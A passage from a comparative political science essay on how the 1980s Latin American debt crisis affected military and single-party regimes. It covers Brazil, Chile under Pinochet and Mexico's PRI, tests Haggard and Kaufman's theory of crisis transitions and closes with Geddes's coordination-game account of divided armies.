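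The slump mattered most for the choice of successor. Lamounier plays down the role of the economic crisis because the opposition had already outpolled the government in 1978, when the economy was growing. But in 1978 the government could still turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats. By 1984 it depended on PDS politicians whose voters and business backers had turned against the government. Maluf's candidacy gave these politicians a reason to leave the party, and the Diretas Já campaign showed that they would lose little by doing so. With a more popular government and a less divisive candidate, the PDS would probably have kept its thirty-vote lead. The economy grew by more than 5 per cent a year in 1984 and 1985, but inflation was still above 200 per cent and industry had yet to make up for several years of lost growth.

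The officers lost control of the succession but kept most of their independence. In a comparison of Brazil and Spain reviewed by Gillespie, Mainwaring and Donald Share count continued military autonomy and a taboo on punishing members of the old regime among the features of this kind of transition. The government had treated its 1979 amnesty as covering its own torturers, so Brazil held no trials like those in Argentina. The army, navy and air force each kept a minister in the cabinet until 1999. According to a study of civil–military relations published in Brazzil, several scholars, including Stepan and O'Donnell, expected the terms of the transition to hamper Brazilian democracy for a long time. Brazil's officers had not needed a formal pact like Uruguay's Naval Club pact, because their own electoral college chose the new president and their constitution stayed in force until 1988.

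## Chile and Mexico: governments that outlasted the crisis

Chile's output fell by about 14 per cent in 1982, a larger fall than any of the four countries whose officers gave up power had in a single year. Unemployment passed 23 per cent, yet General Augusto Pinochet, who had led the government since the 1973 coup, stayed in office until March 1990. Mexico's civilian ruling party announced the default that set off the regional crisis, yet it kept the presidency until 2000. An economic collapse of this size is therefore not enough to end a dictatorship. Both governments eventually lost power through a vote, while their economies were growing.

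### The crash of 1982

In June 1979 Chile abandoned its own brief tablita and fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar. The economists behind the policy, known as the "Chicago boys", expected any trade imbalance to correct itself. If the country bought more abroad than it sold, dollars would leave, money would become scarce, and wages and prices would fall until Chilean goods could compete again. Country Studies' *The Debt Crisis* attributes the peso's severe overvaluation by mid-1982 to this hands-off approach. The law tied wages to past inflation, so they could not fall as the theory required. When foreign lending began to decline in late 1981, firms instead went bankrupt and workers lost their jobs.

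Much of the foreign money had gone to a few conglomerates that owned banks and used them to finance their own companies. At the end of 1982, firms connected with the Banco de Santiago accounted for 42 per cent of its loans. Such a bank has little reason to call in a bad loan, since doing so could ruin its owner. Other banks also lent carelessly. *Pinochet Under Siege*, a 1983 report, mentions 25 banks that had lent the sugar company CRAV more than $230 million without adequate security.

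Official figures understated the losses of Chile's failed banks. *Chilean Banking Crisis of the 1980s* (Sanhueza 2001) examines the sixteen banks and finance companies that the state closed. Their reported bad debts ranged from 1 to 12 per cent of their loans, but their losses, including the expense of winding them up, ranged from 30 to 120 per cent.

The government took over the first eight of these institutions in November 1981, nine months before Mexico's announcement. It kept the exchange rate fixed until June 1982, then devalued the peso without warning. By the end of the year a dollar cost about 73 pesos, so the peso value of dollar debts had almost doubled. In January 1983 the government took control of five more banks and dissolved another three. Despite its commitment to free markets, it now controlled more than half of the financial system.

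The central bank also bought bad loans from banks that were still open but would have failed if they had set aside enough money to cover those loans. At first the central bank gave them no cash and required them to buy the loans back on a fixed schedule, which improved their accounts but not their solvency. Later it paid in cash and let them buy the loans back out of future profits, which saved many of them. Sanhueza estimates that these purchases cost 6.7 per cent of a year's output and the closures 10.6 per cent. Neither figure includes the cheap dollars the government sold to firms with foreign debts, which helps explain why other estimates are much higher. Barandiarán and Hernández, in *Origins and Resolution of a Banking Crisis*, find that the government made mistakes and corrected them as it went along, but the economy recovered relatively quickly.

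### Protests, talks and a state of siege

The copper workers' confederation and opposition groups called for monthly national protests until the government changed its economic policy and eased its restrictions on unions and politics. The first took place on 11 May 1983 and the second on 14 June. The Press' *Chile clamp defied* (1983) described them as the most open and widespread displays of opposition since the coup. Pinochet told his governors that he had been tolerant long enough and that future organisers would face prosecution, internal exile or expulsion. The protests continued, and some of the middle class joined them.

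In August the parties of the centre and moderate left formed the Democratic Alliance. That month Pinochet appointed a mostly civilian cabinet and began to let exiles return. His interior minister, Sergio Onofre Jarpa, negotiated with the opposition and said the government was considering legalising parties in 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chile Under Pinochet*.

The talks failed because the opposition demanded Pinochet's immediate resignation and he refused to change the timetable in his constitution. But they helped him, because many middle-class protesters stayed at home while a negotiated solution seemed possible, and the protests of October 1983 were smaller. On 6 November 1984, after the protests had revived, Pinochet declared a state of siege. Three weeks later, police with night sticks and water cannon confronted opposition leaders who began to sing the national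 anthem in Santiago's main square, according to The New York Review of Books.

### Why the government held

Gillespie asks why poor economic performance divided Argentina's officers but not Chile's. One likely reason is that Chile's officers had no succession to fight over. Argentina's generals had to choose a new president in 1980, just as the banks were failing, and the next year he was removed by the army commander, a post he did not hold himself. Pinochet was both president and army commander, and his term ran until 1989.

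Pinochet also controlled officers' careers. Remmer (1989), in *Military rule in Latin America*, describes Chile as a durable and personal regime. As Weeks (2000) summarises her argument, Pinochet concentrated power in himself rather than in the military as an institution, using the intelligence agency DINA and promoting loyal officers through personal ties. He forced out the air force commander, General Gustavo Leigh, in 1978, but records of the junta's decisions show that the heads of the other services kept significant powers. Chile was therefore somewhere between a military government and a personalist regime.

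The constitution of 1980 gave the officers and their supporters a date to wait for. Pinochet would stay in office for eight years, after which the commanders would name a single candidate for voters to accept or reject. The government claimed that 67 per cent of voters approved the constitution, in a vote that Morales and Rubilar (2017) consider flawed in *El efecto de las predisposiciones políticas y las condiciones sociales*. Uruguay's officers lost a constitutional vote eleven weeks later, also in a growing economy, so the boom of 1980 cannot explain Pinochet's success. But the timetable spared him an election during the slump. Voters in Uruguay and Brazil had a chance to punish the officers in November 1982, while Chileans had to wait until 1988.

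Business owners had more to fear from civilian rule in Chile than in Uruguay or Brazil. Salvador Allende's left-wing government had taken over many companies before the coup, and the left might well return to power. This fits O'Donnell's earlier argument that a coup's supporters stay loyal longer where they were more frightened beforehand. In Gillespie's view, the protests unintentionally scared the upper classes into renewed support for Pinochet. Business associations still pressed for changes, and the government dropped its more dogmatic economists and raised tariffs. Chile's owners could therefore get a different policy without the change of government that São Paulo's industrialists had concluded they needed.

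Pinochet could also reward and punish poorer people. Around half a million Chileans worked on emergency employment programmes during the slump, and the authorities excluded protesters from them. Truckers and small shopkeepers received concessions when they threatened to join the protests. The political scientist Carlos Huneeus, whose work Gillespie reviews, concludes that the crisis increased people's dependence on the state faster than it reduced what the state could give them. Huneeus also cites opinion surveys in which Chileans did not blame the president for the disaster. If so, Krishnarajan's chain would have stopped at its second step, dissatisfaction with the regime, though people living under a dictatorship may not tell a pollster whom they blame.

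The opposition could not agree on how to remove Pinochet. The centre hoped that peaceful protest would weaken his support in the military and lead to elections, while the Communists and their allies wanted an insurrection. In August 1985 eleven parties, from the centre-right to the socialists, signed a National Accord calling for free elections, with the backing of Cardinal Juan Francisco Fresno. Country Studies recounts that Pinochet refused to meet the Accord's leaders, even when the cardinal asked him to, and that his aides worked to set the signatories against one another. In September 1986 the Communists' armed branch attacked Pinochet's motorcade, killing five bodyguards but leaving him unhurt. Conservatives rallied to the government, and foreign democracies became more cautious about supporting the opposition.

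Foreign credit also helped. Washington and the banks had cut off García Meza's Bolivia, but the IMF and the World Bank supported Chile's recovery programme. The Chilean state took over the foreign debts of the banks it closed in 1983, so foreign lenders lost less than they might have.

Repression made all of this easier, but Chile's neighbours were repressive too. Gillespie judged that even after the crackdown of 1986, Chileans were in most respects freer than Uruguayans had been before the Naval Club pact. The army's unity seems to have mattered most. As the sociologist Manuel Antonio Garretón pointed out in an essay Gillespie reviews, the opposition could end military rule only by getting the armed forces to decide to withdraw, and neither the slump nor the protests divided the army enough for that.

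### A boom and a lost vote

In early 1985 Pinochet appointed as finance minister Hernán Büchi, an economist who favoured free markets but was willing to manage the exchange rate. Large devaluations, followed by frequent small ones, kept Chilean exports cheap. Country Studies puts the peso's real depreciation between 1982 and 1988 at about 90 per cent, which presumably means that foreign goods became about 90 per cent more expensive relative to Chilean ones. Büchi cut tariffs from 35 to 15 per cent and sold the rescued banks and companies back to private owners, often at very low prices, according to critics. Better export prices also helped.

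Büchi's team also reduced the foreign debt by swapping it for shares. A foreign bank that doubted Chile would repay a $1 million loan might, for example, sell the claim to an investor for $650,000. The investor would exchange it in Chile for pesos worth $900,000 and buy shares in a Chilean company. The bank would recover part of its money, the investor would get the shares at a discount, and Chile would no longer owe the $1 million. Between 1985 and 1991 Chile retired an estimated $10.5 billion of debt through such schemes, most of it in exchange for shares.

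By 1988 Chile's economy was growing by about 7 per cent a year. On 30 August the military commanders nominated Pinochet, aged 72, for another eight years as president, subject to a plebiscite on 5 October. The opposition had long rejected this procedure, but in 1987 its main leaders decided to register their supporters and compete. Pinochet lost, with 43 per cent voting for him and 54.7 per cent against.

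Economic discontent persisted despite the recovery. Centro de Estudios Públicos' *Estudio Nacional de Opinion Publica, Septiembre 1988* (1989) reports interviews with 2,038 adults in the weeks before the vote. Only 18 per cent called the economy good or very good, while 37 per cent called it bad or very bad. Among those planning to vote No, who could give more than one reason, 38 per cent cited poverty or the economic situation, 29 per cent human rights violations and 27 per cent the lack of jobs.

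| Task | Opposition (%) | Government (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 42 | 36 |
| Reducing inflation | 42 | 30 |
| Reducing unemployment | 56 | 28 |
| Reducing poverty | 53 | 28 |
| Respecting human rights | 61 | 20 |
| Building housing | 35 | 51 |
| Keeping public order | 30 | 56 |

The survey probably understates Pinochet's support, since only 27 per cent said they would vote Yes and 23 per cent were undecided. Even so, three years into a recovery, more respondents trusted the opposition to deliver growth than trusted the government to. Fear of disorder was Pinochet's best argument. Among Yes voters, 49 per cent gave order, stability or fear of change as a reason, and 11 per cent cited economic policy.

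One explanation is that growth had only begun to make up for what people had lost. The economist Escalante compares Chile with a weighted average of similar countries and finds that its income per person lagged far behind from the 1973 coup until at least 1988. The gains were also uneven. Morales and Rubilar find that poorer Chileans, men and the young were more likely to support the No, and that the left had drawn on much the same groups in the 1970 election, so the past probably mattered as well as the economy. They also show that the No was ahead in November 1987, long before the opposition got fifteen minutes of television a night. Boas (2018), in *Voting for Democracy*, finds that the opposition's advertisements won further votes.

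Pinochet did not intend to accept defeat. *Oscars* (Kornbluh 2013) describes declassified US records showing that his aides planned to delay the results, provoke street clashes and use the clashes as an excuse to suspend the vote. Washington learned of the plan and warned the Chilean government against it. On the night of the vote, the police refused an order to lift the cordon that kept demonstrators off the capital's streets.

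At about one in the morning on the night of the plebiscite, Pinochet asked the junta for emergency powers and spoke of having troops seize Santiago. The air force commander, General Fernando Matthei, refused, and so did the police commander and the army's representative on the junta. Matthei had already told reporters that the No seemed to have won, in order to limit Pinochet's options. This account comes from *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a report that the Defense Intelligence Agency marked as not finally evaluated, but it is consistent with Matthei's public statements. Pinochet's personal hold on the army had kept him in power through the slump, but he needed the other commanders to overturn a vote.

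The commanders could safely refuse because their constitution protected them under civilian rule. Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat, won the election of December 1989 and became president on 11 March 1990. Pinochet remained army commander until 1998, and *Chile and the search for modernization of its army* (2020) notes that the constitution made commanders-in-chief irremovable. The officers also kept their seats on a National Security Council, a guaranteed share of copper revenue and a 1978 amnesty that covered the years of the worst repression. Chile's army was as united as Uruguay's, but it had written its terms into the constitution two years before its country's slump began, while Uruguay's had negotiated a few temporary powers during a slump.

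### What Mexico's party could offer

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had governed under various names since 1929, in a single-party regime that controlled access to political office and government jobs. According to the IMF history, Mexico was at fault for overestimating how long high oil prices would last, a mistake made under PRI rule. Output fell by about 4 per cent in 1983, less than in Chile, but recovery took much longer, and inflation reached about 160 per cent in 1987. *Transitions into democracy* counts Mexico among five governments that experienced political turbulence connected with the crisis.

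The PRI had a regular way to replace an unpopular leader. A Mexican president served one six-year term, chose the party's next candidate and then left. José López Portillo, who was president when Mexico stopped paying its debts, handed over to Miguel de la Madrid less than four months later, in December 1982. De la Madrid had won the election in July, so Mexico changed presidents without a coup or a forced removal. Argentina, by contrast, had four military presidents in the two years from March 1981, counting the general who filled in after Galtieri.

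The same rule gave ambitious people a reason to stay loyal. Governors could never serve a second term, and members of Congress could not run for immediate re-election, so thousands of posts became vacant on a known schedule. Politicians who missed one post could hope for the next only if they stayed in the party. A junta has fewer posts to share, and most go to officers. The PRI also included the main union and peasant organisations, and it gave their leaders offices and their members land, housing or subsidised food. In December 1987 the government used these ties to negotiate a pact with unions and business to restrain wages and prices, and inflation fell steeply the next year. Siles had faced general strikes over similar efforts in Bolivia.

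Mexico's ruling party kept many of its rivals inside the system by letting them win seats and campaign money, though not, in practice, the presidency. A 1977 reform made it easier for parties to register and reserved 100 of the 400 seats in the lower house for minority parties. Huntington had recommended a party like Mexico's to Brazil's officers, but according to Gillespie, Lamounier considered a lasting "Mexicanization" of Brazil impossible. Mexico's party had spent decades building links with workers and peasants, while Brazil's officers had come to power partly to keep such groups out of politics.

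The slump did weaken the PRI. Austerity left it with less to distribute, and in 1987 Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the son of a revered former president, left the party after its leaders refused to open up the selection of its next presidential candidate. During the 1988 election, the system for reporting early results stopped working. The official count later gave the PRI just over half the vote, but many Mexicans believed that Cárdenas had won. The party stayed in power through another financial crash in 1995, when output fell by about 6 per cent. In 1996 it accepted an electoral authority independent of the government. In 2000, with the economy growing quickly, it lost the presidency to Vicente Fox.

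## Haggard and Kaufman's explanation, tested on the cases

By March 1985, less than three years after Mexico's announcement, four military governments had left power, while Pinochet and the PRI stayed in power until their economies were growing again. Haggard and Kaufman (1995) built a general explanation around such contrasts in *The Political Economy of Democratic Transitions*. They restated it in an article with the same title in *Transitions to Democracy* (1997), a special issue of *Comparative Politics*.

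Much of the earlier work explained the end of dictatorships by the choices of leaders in government and opposition. Haggard and Kaufman agreed that leaders make the decision but argued that economic conditions and institutions determine what those leaders want and what they can get. Wikisum's *Haggard and Kaufman*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, summarizes this argument as "Context matters."

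### Crisis and non-crisis transitions

Haggard and Kaufman's theory concerns only crises, meaning slumps that do not correct themselves. In a crisis, the government has to decide who will bear a lasting loss. After a bad harvest, by contrast, growth returns the next year without the government having to do anything unpopular.

The book compares twelve middle-income countries in Latin America and Asia. Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Peru, Uruguay and the Philippines had crisis transitions, in which the old rulers left during an economic crisis. Chile, South Korea, Thailand and Turkey had non-crisis transitions, in which the rulers left while the economy was doing reasonably well. In Mexico and Taiwan, a dominant party was still in power when the book came out and was slowly opening up the system. Haggard and Kaufman expected crises to have the strongest effect in middle-income countries because,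 as Wikisum explains, poorer societies have fewer organised groups that could turn hardship into pressure.

This classification is based on the state of the economy when the military left power, so Chile counts as a non-crisis case despite the crash of 1982. A study that looked only at crisis transitions would overstate how often slumps bring down military governments, because it would leave out every government that survived one. Haggard and Kaufman avoid this by including a chapter on these governments, "Surviving Crises, Withdrawing in Good Times".

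### How a slump breaks the authoritarian bargain

The theory starts from the authoritarian bargain, in which groups accept exclusion from power in return for economic benefits. Industrialists tolerate generals who provide cheap credit and prevent strikes. Civil servants and skilled workers may accept them as long as pay is rising, and officers get bigger budgets and jobs in state companies.

A modest fall in revenue can wipe out these benefits because other bills come first. Suppose a government collects 100 and spends 20 on foreign interest, 50 on wages and basic services, and 30 on subsidies and contracts for its supporters. A slump then cuts revenue to 85, and higher interest rates double the interest bill to 40. Interest, wages and basic services now come to 90, so the government is 5 short before it spends anything on its supporters. It can print money, cut wages or stop paying foreign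 banks, but each option turns someone against it.

Business owners can react faster than any other group. They can send savings abroad and stop investing without organising anything, and this deepens the slump. According to the summary in *Will the International Economic Crisis Undermine Struggling Democracies?* (Brower and Carothers, 2009), the debt crisis led many business leaders to doubt that their governments could cope, and they left the ruling coalition. *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2016) repeats the earlier book's point that elites also defect when reforms take away their "policy rents", the income a firm earns only because of a government favour such as a high tariff or a subsidised loan. A government that postpones reform therefore loses investors' confidence, but if it reforms, it may lose the support of the firms that depend most on its favours.

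Middle-class and popular groups protest over lost jobs and falling wages, and opposition movements use the bad times to recruit. This makes repression more expensive just when money is short. Police and soldiers face larger crowds, which now include former government supporters.

According to Wikisum, Haggard and Kaufman trace the immediate cause of nearly every military withdrawal from power to a split within the political and military elite, and ask how economic conditions help produce it. Officers may disagree about whether to devalue, whose budget to cut, or whether governing is worth the damage it does to the armed forces. Soft-liners come to believe that further coercion does them more harm than good, and look for a way to negotiate their exit. A moderate opposition makes this easier because the officers can expect tolerable terms from it.

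Haggard and Kaufman's theory covers a route that Krishnarajan's four steps largely leave out, in which business owners and military officers can turn against a government before any crowd has challenged it. But the theory is hard to test because private doubts leave less evidence than strikes do.

### Why parties hold out longer, and who gets better terms

Haggard and Kaufman expect single-party regimes to survive a slump better than military governments. Brower and Carothers give three reasons. Single-party regimes have more centralised organisations and strong coercive forces, which make splits at the top less likely, and years of patronage have usually tied the main interest groups to the party. A union leader who owes a seat in Congress to the party has more to lose by calling a strike than one the army has banned.

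Military and party rulers also differ in what they can do if they give up power. Haggard and Kaufman point out in the 2016 review that officers can return to the barracks if governing begins to strain the unity of the armed forces. They keep their rank, pay and weapons. Party politicians don't have that option, because they hold their following together with jobs and contracts from the government they would be giving up. They therefore have good reason to stay united and fight to keep power. The political scientists Minxin Pei and David Adesnik, whom Brower and Carothers cite, counted ten economic crises in one-party regimes in Asia and Latin America, none of which led to a change of government.

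The theory also predicts what departing rulers will keep. They bargain with the opposition over the constitution, who may stand for election and, in these countries, whether courts may try officers for murder and torture. Wikisum reports that rulers who had brought a crisis under control had much more influence over such negotiations. They could threaten to stay, since business and part of the public might accept it, and they could hope to win votes after leaving office. Officers with an empty treasury are less able to threaten this, and the opposition can wait for their position to get worse, as Argentina's parties did after the Falklands defeat.

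### The six countries compared

The table applies these predictions to the six countries. The output figures show the total change over the last two calendar years before the handover, counting the handover year itself if the handover came late in it. The inflation figures are for each of those two years, except in Bolivia, where they cover the twelve months to August 1981 and to October 1982. Uruguay's output figure is the part of its one-sixth fall in 1982–84 that came after 1982. All figures are rounded.

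| Country and exit | Output (%) | Inflation (%) | Opening before the slump? | First important defectors | Division among officers | What the old rulers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia, October 1982 | −10 | over 50, then 308 | Attempted in 1978, reversed in 1980 | Church, advisers and two garrison commanders, 1980 | Severe: mutinies and coups | No formal guarantees |
| Argentina, December 1983 | −2 | 210, then 434 | No | Generals critical of economic policy, 1980 | Severe, and worse after the war | Almost nothing; Congress annulled their amnesty |
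| Uruguay, March 1985 | about −8 | 52, then 66 | Yes, timetable after the 1980 vote | Voters, 1980; later the ranchers | Moderate; united in the final talks | Brief control of senior appointments; amnesty in 1986 |
| Brazil, March 1985 | +2 | 211, then 223 | Yes, from 1974 | Some industrialists, 1978; most business by 1983 | Serious in the 1970s, limited by 1984 | Amnesty, cabinet posts, their constitution until 1988 |
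| Chile, March 1990 | +18 | 13, then 21 | Yes, timetable in the 1980 constitution | Part of the middle class, 1983, for a time | Slight until the night of the 1988 vote | Irremovable commanders, copper money, amnesty |
| Mexico, December 2000 | +8 | 12, then 9 | Yes, reform of 1977 | Cárdenas's faction of the party, 1987 | Civilian regime | Largest bloc in Congress and most governorships |

The cases don't divide cleanly into crisis and non-crisis exits. Output was growing in both Argentina and Brazil in the final year of military rule, and Brazil's output also rose over the last two years taken together. Only inflation clearly makes Brazil a crisis case. Haggard and Kaufman count either low growth or high inflation as a crisis, so Brazil still qualifies, and its industry had not yet recovered what it lost after 1980. The choice of measure still matters. Gasiorowski (1995), in *Economic Crisis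 and Political Regime Change*, found that recessions had no effect on transitions to democracy in the developing world, while high inflation may have helped them in the late 1980s.

The dates of the openings are a bigger difficulty for the explanation. Of the six governments, only Argentina's military clearly began talking to the parties after its slump had started. In Brazil, Uruguay, Chile and Mexico the opening came before the slump, so an early opening does not distinguish the governments that fell from those that lasted.

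But the rulers had designed these openings so that they would stay in control, and the slump interfered with their plans. It helped break up the party that was supposed to choose Brazil's next president. In Uruguay, where voters had already rejected the officers' plan, it made a second attempt harder. Pinochet's timetable meant that he did not face a vote during the worst years. The theory explains why rulers lost control of an opening much better than it explains why they began one.

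### Business, protest and divided officers

Brazil is the best case for the argument about business, because businessmen's approval of the government collapsed there between 1980 and 1983. The other countries support it less well, since Bolivian business had grievances besides the economy, Argentine business owners could not remove anyone from power, and Uruguay's indebted manufacturers stayed out of politics.

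Chilean business owners suffered the worst crash and mostly stayed with Pinochet because they feared the left more. The prediction that losses drive business away from a military regime therefore holds only if civilian rule looks safe for property. Observers could have checked that condition in advance, so it is not merely an ad hoc fix.

Protests did not reliably predict which governments would fall. Neither Chile's monthly protests nor the March 1982 demonstration in Buenos Aires brought down the government, and Brazil's Diretas Já rallies did not win direct elections. Even in Bolivia, where strikes forced real concessions, the officers had already promised to leave power when the general strike began in September 1982.

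Divisions among officers distinguish the cases better. Bolivia's and Argentina's forces were the most divided and kept the least when they left power, while Chile's commanders stayed united through the slump. But the slump was only one cause of these divisions. Cocaine money also divided Bolivia's officers, and defeat in the Falklands War divided Argentina's. The economy most clearly divided an army in Argentina in 1980 and 1981, and that split brought a hardliner to power.

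### The terms of exit

The prediction about exit terms holds if one compares Chile with the other military governments. Pinochet left during a boom with his guarantees intact. Bolivia's officers left during an economic collapse, and in 1993 the country's Supreme Court sentenced García Meza to thirty years in prison.

Haggard and Kaufman's explanation works less well among the four crisis transitions. Uruguay's slump was deeper than Argentina's, yet Uruguay's officers avoided trial. Mainwaring and Viola, in *Transitions to Democracy: Brazil and Argentina in the 1980s*, contrast Brazil's "limited and unfinished transition initiated from above" with Argentina's "transition after regime collapse". They compare how far the old elite controlled each transition and how sharply the new government broke with the old one. Argentina's defeat in the Falklands explains more of that contrast than economic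 output does.

Pinochet's guarantees dated from 1980. Uruguay's officers asked for comparable powers that year, in a growing economy, and did not get them, so growth alone does not explain the favorable terms in Chile. At most, these cases support the view that a crisis reduces the officers' bargaining power and that the unity of the army determines how much they keep. With only five military governments to compare, one of which had lost a war, nobody can separate the effect of crisis from that of army unity with much confidence.

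Mexico roughly fits the theory's prediction for single-party regimes, since the PRI outlasted two crashes and left office with most of its organisation intact. But austerity contributed to the party's most dangerous split, the departure of Cárdenas, so a regular supply of posts did not make it immune to division.

### Splits within the regime

O'Donnell, who had explained the coups of the 1960s and 1970s, later worked with the political scientist Philippe Schmitter on how authoritarian governments end. Their book *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986) argues that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime, above all between hard-liners and soft-liners. Soft-liners believe that the regime will eventually need some kind of electoral approval and should open up while it can still set the conditions. The course of the transition then depends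 a good deal on skill, nerve and luck.

This approach predates the debt crisis. Middlebrook's *Notes on Transitions from Authoritarian Rule in Latin America and Latin Europe* reports on a conference on the subject held in Washington in October 1980, nearly two years before Mexico stopped paying its foreign debt. That timing fits Brazil, where Geisel was already struggling with his own security services while the economy was growing. A theory that begins with economic crisis explains little about why he opened the political system.

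Like O'Donnell and Schmitter, Haggard and Kaufman treat splits in the elite as the proximate cause of transition, but they also ask what produces the splits and what each faction can offer its allies afterwards. O'Donnell and Schmitter give the better account of how the process began in Brazil and Uruguay, while Haggard and Kaufman better explain why Brazil's soft-liners, who had planned to hand over to reliable civilians from their own party, ended up with Tancredo Neves. Neither theory predicts the Argentine landing in the Falklands.

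### Remmer's doubts

Karen Remmer questioned how much political change the debt crisis had caused. In a 1991 article, *The Political Impact of Economic Crisis in Latin America in the 1980s*, she studied the region's elections between 1982 and 1990. Voters punished the parties in office and switched allegiance in large numbers, but they did not necessarily turn to extremists. Nor did economic misery destroy the agreement among politicians on which the new democracies rested. Brower and Carothers also cite her later work on South America from 1944 to 1994 as one of several studies finding that democracies withstood economic crises better than authoritarian governments did.

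On this evidence, a slump hurts whoever is in office, and in 1982 many governments were military. The debt crisis did not favour democracy as such. The Depression of the 1930s had weakened democracy in some of the same countries. Argentina's army overthrew an elected president in 1930, and Uruguay's elected president closed Congress in 1933.

Most of this is compatible with Haggard and Kaufman's explanation. An elected government can lose office while democracy survives, as Siles's did in Bolivia during the hyperinflation. A military government has usually abolished the procedure that angry citizens could use to replace it, so a demand for new policies easily becomes a demand for a new political system. But Remmer's findings rule out the stronger claim that economic failure by itself pushes countries towards democracy.

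### Labour and the question of moderation

In the 1997 special issue, Ruth Berins Collier and James Mahoney objected that research on transitions paid too much attention to elites. They compared South America with southern Europe and found that unions often went beyond complaints about wages and openly demanded democracy. Unions helped make some countries ungovernable and kept up the pressure once negotiations had begun. Their protests also helped left-wing parties win a place in the new system.

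The strikes by Bolivia's miners support this view, as do those by São Paulo's metalworkers, which came before Brazil's recession. Hardship therefore cannot fully explain labour's part, although an account in which popular groups react to a broken bargain tends to treat it as the whole explanation. A slump may make workers angrier, but it may also make them harder to organise, as Rial noted of Uruguay.

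Labour opposition does not explain which governments survived, since Pinochet outlasted the protests that Chile's copper workers started. Unions seem to have won the most concessions from governments that had other reasons to be afraid, such as Argentina's after its defeat in the Falklands War.

In *Transitions to Democracy*, Nancy Bermeo challenges another common assumption, that the opposition has to be moderate. She argues that radical demands need not stop a transition as long as the elite does not expect the radicals to win. Haggard and Kaufman gave moderate movements an important role in their explanation because soft-liners prefer to negotiate with people who will treat them well. Bolivia's unions were among the most militant in the region and the officers left anyway, but in Chile the 1986 attack on Pinochet's motorcade drove conservatives back to him. Bermeo's point about expectations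 may explain the difference, since Bolivian conservatives were apparently confident that a left-wing government would fail, while many Chilean conservatives still feared one.

### The fading threat and foreign pressure

Another explanation, which follows from O'Donnell's account of the coups, does not depend on an economic crisis. By the late 1970s the officers had destroyed most of the armed left, so their supporters no longer needed protection from it.

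The fading of the guerrilla threat does not explain the timing of the transitions well. Uruguay's army had beaten the Tupamaros before it closed Parliament in 1973, and Brazil's small guerrilla groups were defeated soon afterwards. Both military governments lasted for more than a decade after their main enemy had gone. Once the threat had faded, their supporters probably had little reason to accept sacrifices, so a slump could damage the governments in 1983 in a way that it might not have in 1973. The fading threat therefore works better as part of Haggard and Kaufman's explanation than as a replacement for it.

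Apart from Britain's defeat of Argentina in the Falklands War, foreign pressure was decisive only in Bolivia, where it worked largely by cutting off loans. The Carter administration criticised repression in Brazil and Uruguay, but both governments followed their own timetables. In Chile, foreign lenders helped Pinochet through the slump, and the United States later helped protect the result of the plebiscite.

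The Cold War gives some reason to doubt that foreign governments drove the withdrawals. Haggard and Kaufman's 2016 review describes a study by the political scientist Carles Boix, which found that democratic great powers tend to tolerate or even support friendly dictatorships when they face a rival power. Latin America's officers left when tension between Washington and Moscow was high. Creditors cared more about being paid than about who governed, and the adjustment programmes they demanded were as hard on elected presidents as on generals. Foreign economic actions probably weakened these governments more than foreign statements about democracy did.

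### How the authors' view changed

By 2016 Haggard and Kaufman had moved away from a single explanation. In their review, they conclude that the search for an overarching theory of democratisation is "probably misguided", because even well-supported generalisations have many exceptions. They recommend studying combinations of causes and the different routes by which countries reach the same result. Argentina's defeat and Brazil's defecting politicians fit this approach more easily than they fit a single model of crisis and withdrawal.

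Haggard and Kaufman had also come to give mass mobilisation more weight. In *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (2016), they and Terence Teo classified the transitions to democracy that two standard datasets record between 1980 and 2008. They labelled a case a "distributive conflict" transition if it met two conditions. Poorer groups, or parties and unions acting for them, must have mobilised over economic grievances strongly enough to threaten the rulers. That mobilisation must then have thrown the rulers out, or made repression so damaging to them that they gave way. They classed all other cases as elite-led. By this rule, 42 of the 79 transitions in one dataset and 36 of the 73 in the other were distributive conflict transitions.

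Haggard and colleagues put Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil and Uruguay in the distributive group, and Chile and Mexico in the elite-led one. The 1995 book's distinction between crisis and non-crisis exits would divide the cases the same way. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Haggard and Kaufman worked on both classifications and some of the codings are generous. The coding rule requires only that mobilisation be a significant factor and that the grievances be partly economic, and Haggard and colleagues say they generally gave theories of class conflict the benefit of the doubt. Bolivia qualifies easily. Brazil's largest rallies demanded a vote for president and came ten years after the opening had begun. Uruguay's unions regrouped after the government had already set the election date. Argentina is the hardest to accept, because the officers decided to give up power within weeks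 of losing a war.

Haggard and Kaufman also had trouble classifying Chile, where they found elements of three elite-led routes: rulers following their own constitutional procedure, negotiations that preserved much of the rulers' influence, and the removal of Pinochet. Mexico was a simpler case, in which rulers abided by the results of elections they had set up.

In their 2016 review, Haggard and Kaufman keep the economic mechanism from 1995 but use it mainly to explain how democracies fail. Elected governments, like dictatorships, need money to keep the loyalty of their soldiers and civil servants. They think new democracies in Latin America and eastern Europe got through terrible economic years partly because people could blame the previous dictatorships, but that excuse does not last forever. They write that economic crisis generated popular support for authoritarian rule in Peru in 1992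 and Niger in 1996.

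## The evidence across many countries

Six countries are too few to show how much a slump matters, so political scientists have looked for the same pattern in much larger samples, one of which covers more than two thousand regimes. Military governments are unusually short-lived compared with other dictatorships. How much economic crises contribute to this is less certain.

### Why a divided army returns to barracks

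In *Authoritarian Breakdown*, the political scientist Geddes (2004) bases her argument on what military officers want. Politicians usually want to stay in office as long as they can, but most professional officers care more about keeping the armed forces disciplined, well equipped, free of civilian meddling in promotions and, above all, united. They most fear one part of the army fighting another.

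Geddes describes the officers' choice as a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what the other does. In the standard example, a couple disagree about whether to see a film or hear a symphony, but both would rather go together than alone. Here the players are two factions of the officer corps, a minority that would like to govern and a majority that would rather stay in the barracks. In the table, each outcome has a score for each faction, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the minority's score first. Only the order of the scores matters.

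| | Majority governs | Majority in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority governs** | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Minority in barracks** | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |

If the whole army is in power, the majority scores 3. It prefers the barracks, but leaving power on its own would split the army and lower its score to 1. If the whole army is in the barracks, the minority scores 3, and a coup without the majority would lower that to 2. Neither faction gains by moving alone, so an army tends to stay where it is until someone makes a convincing first move.

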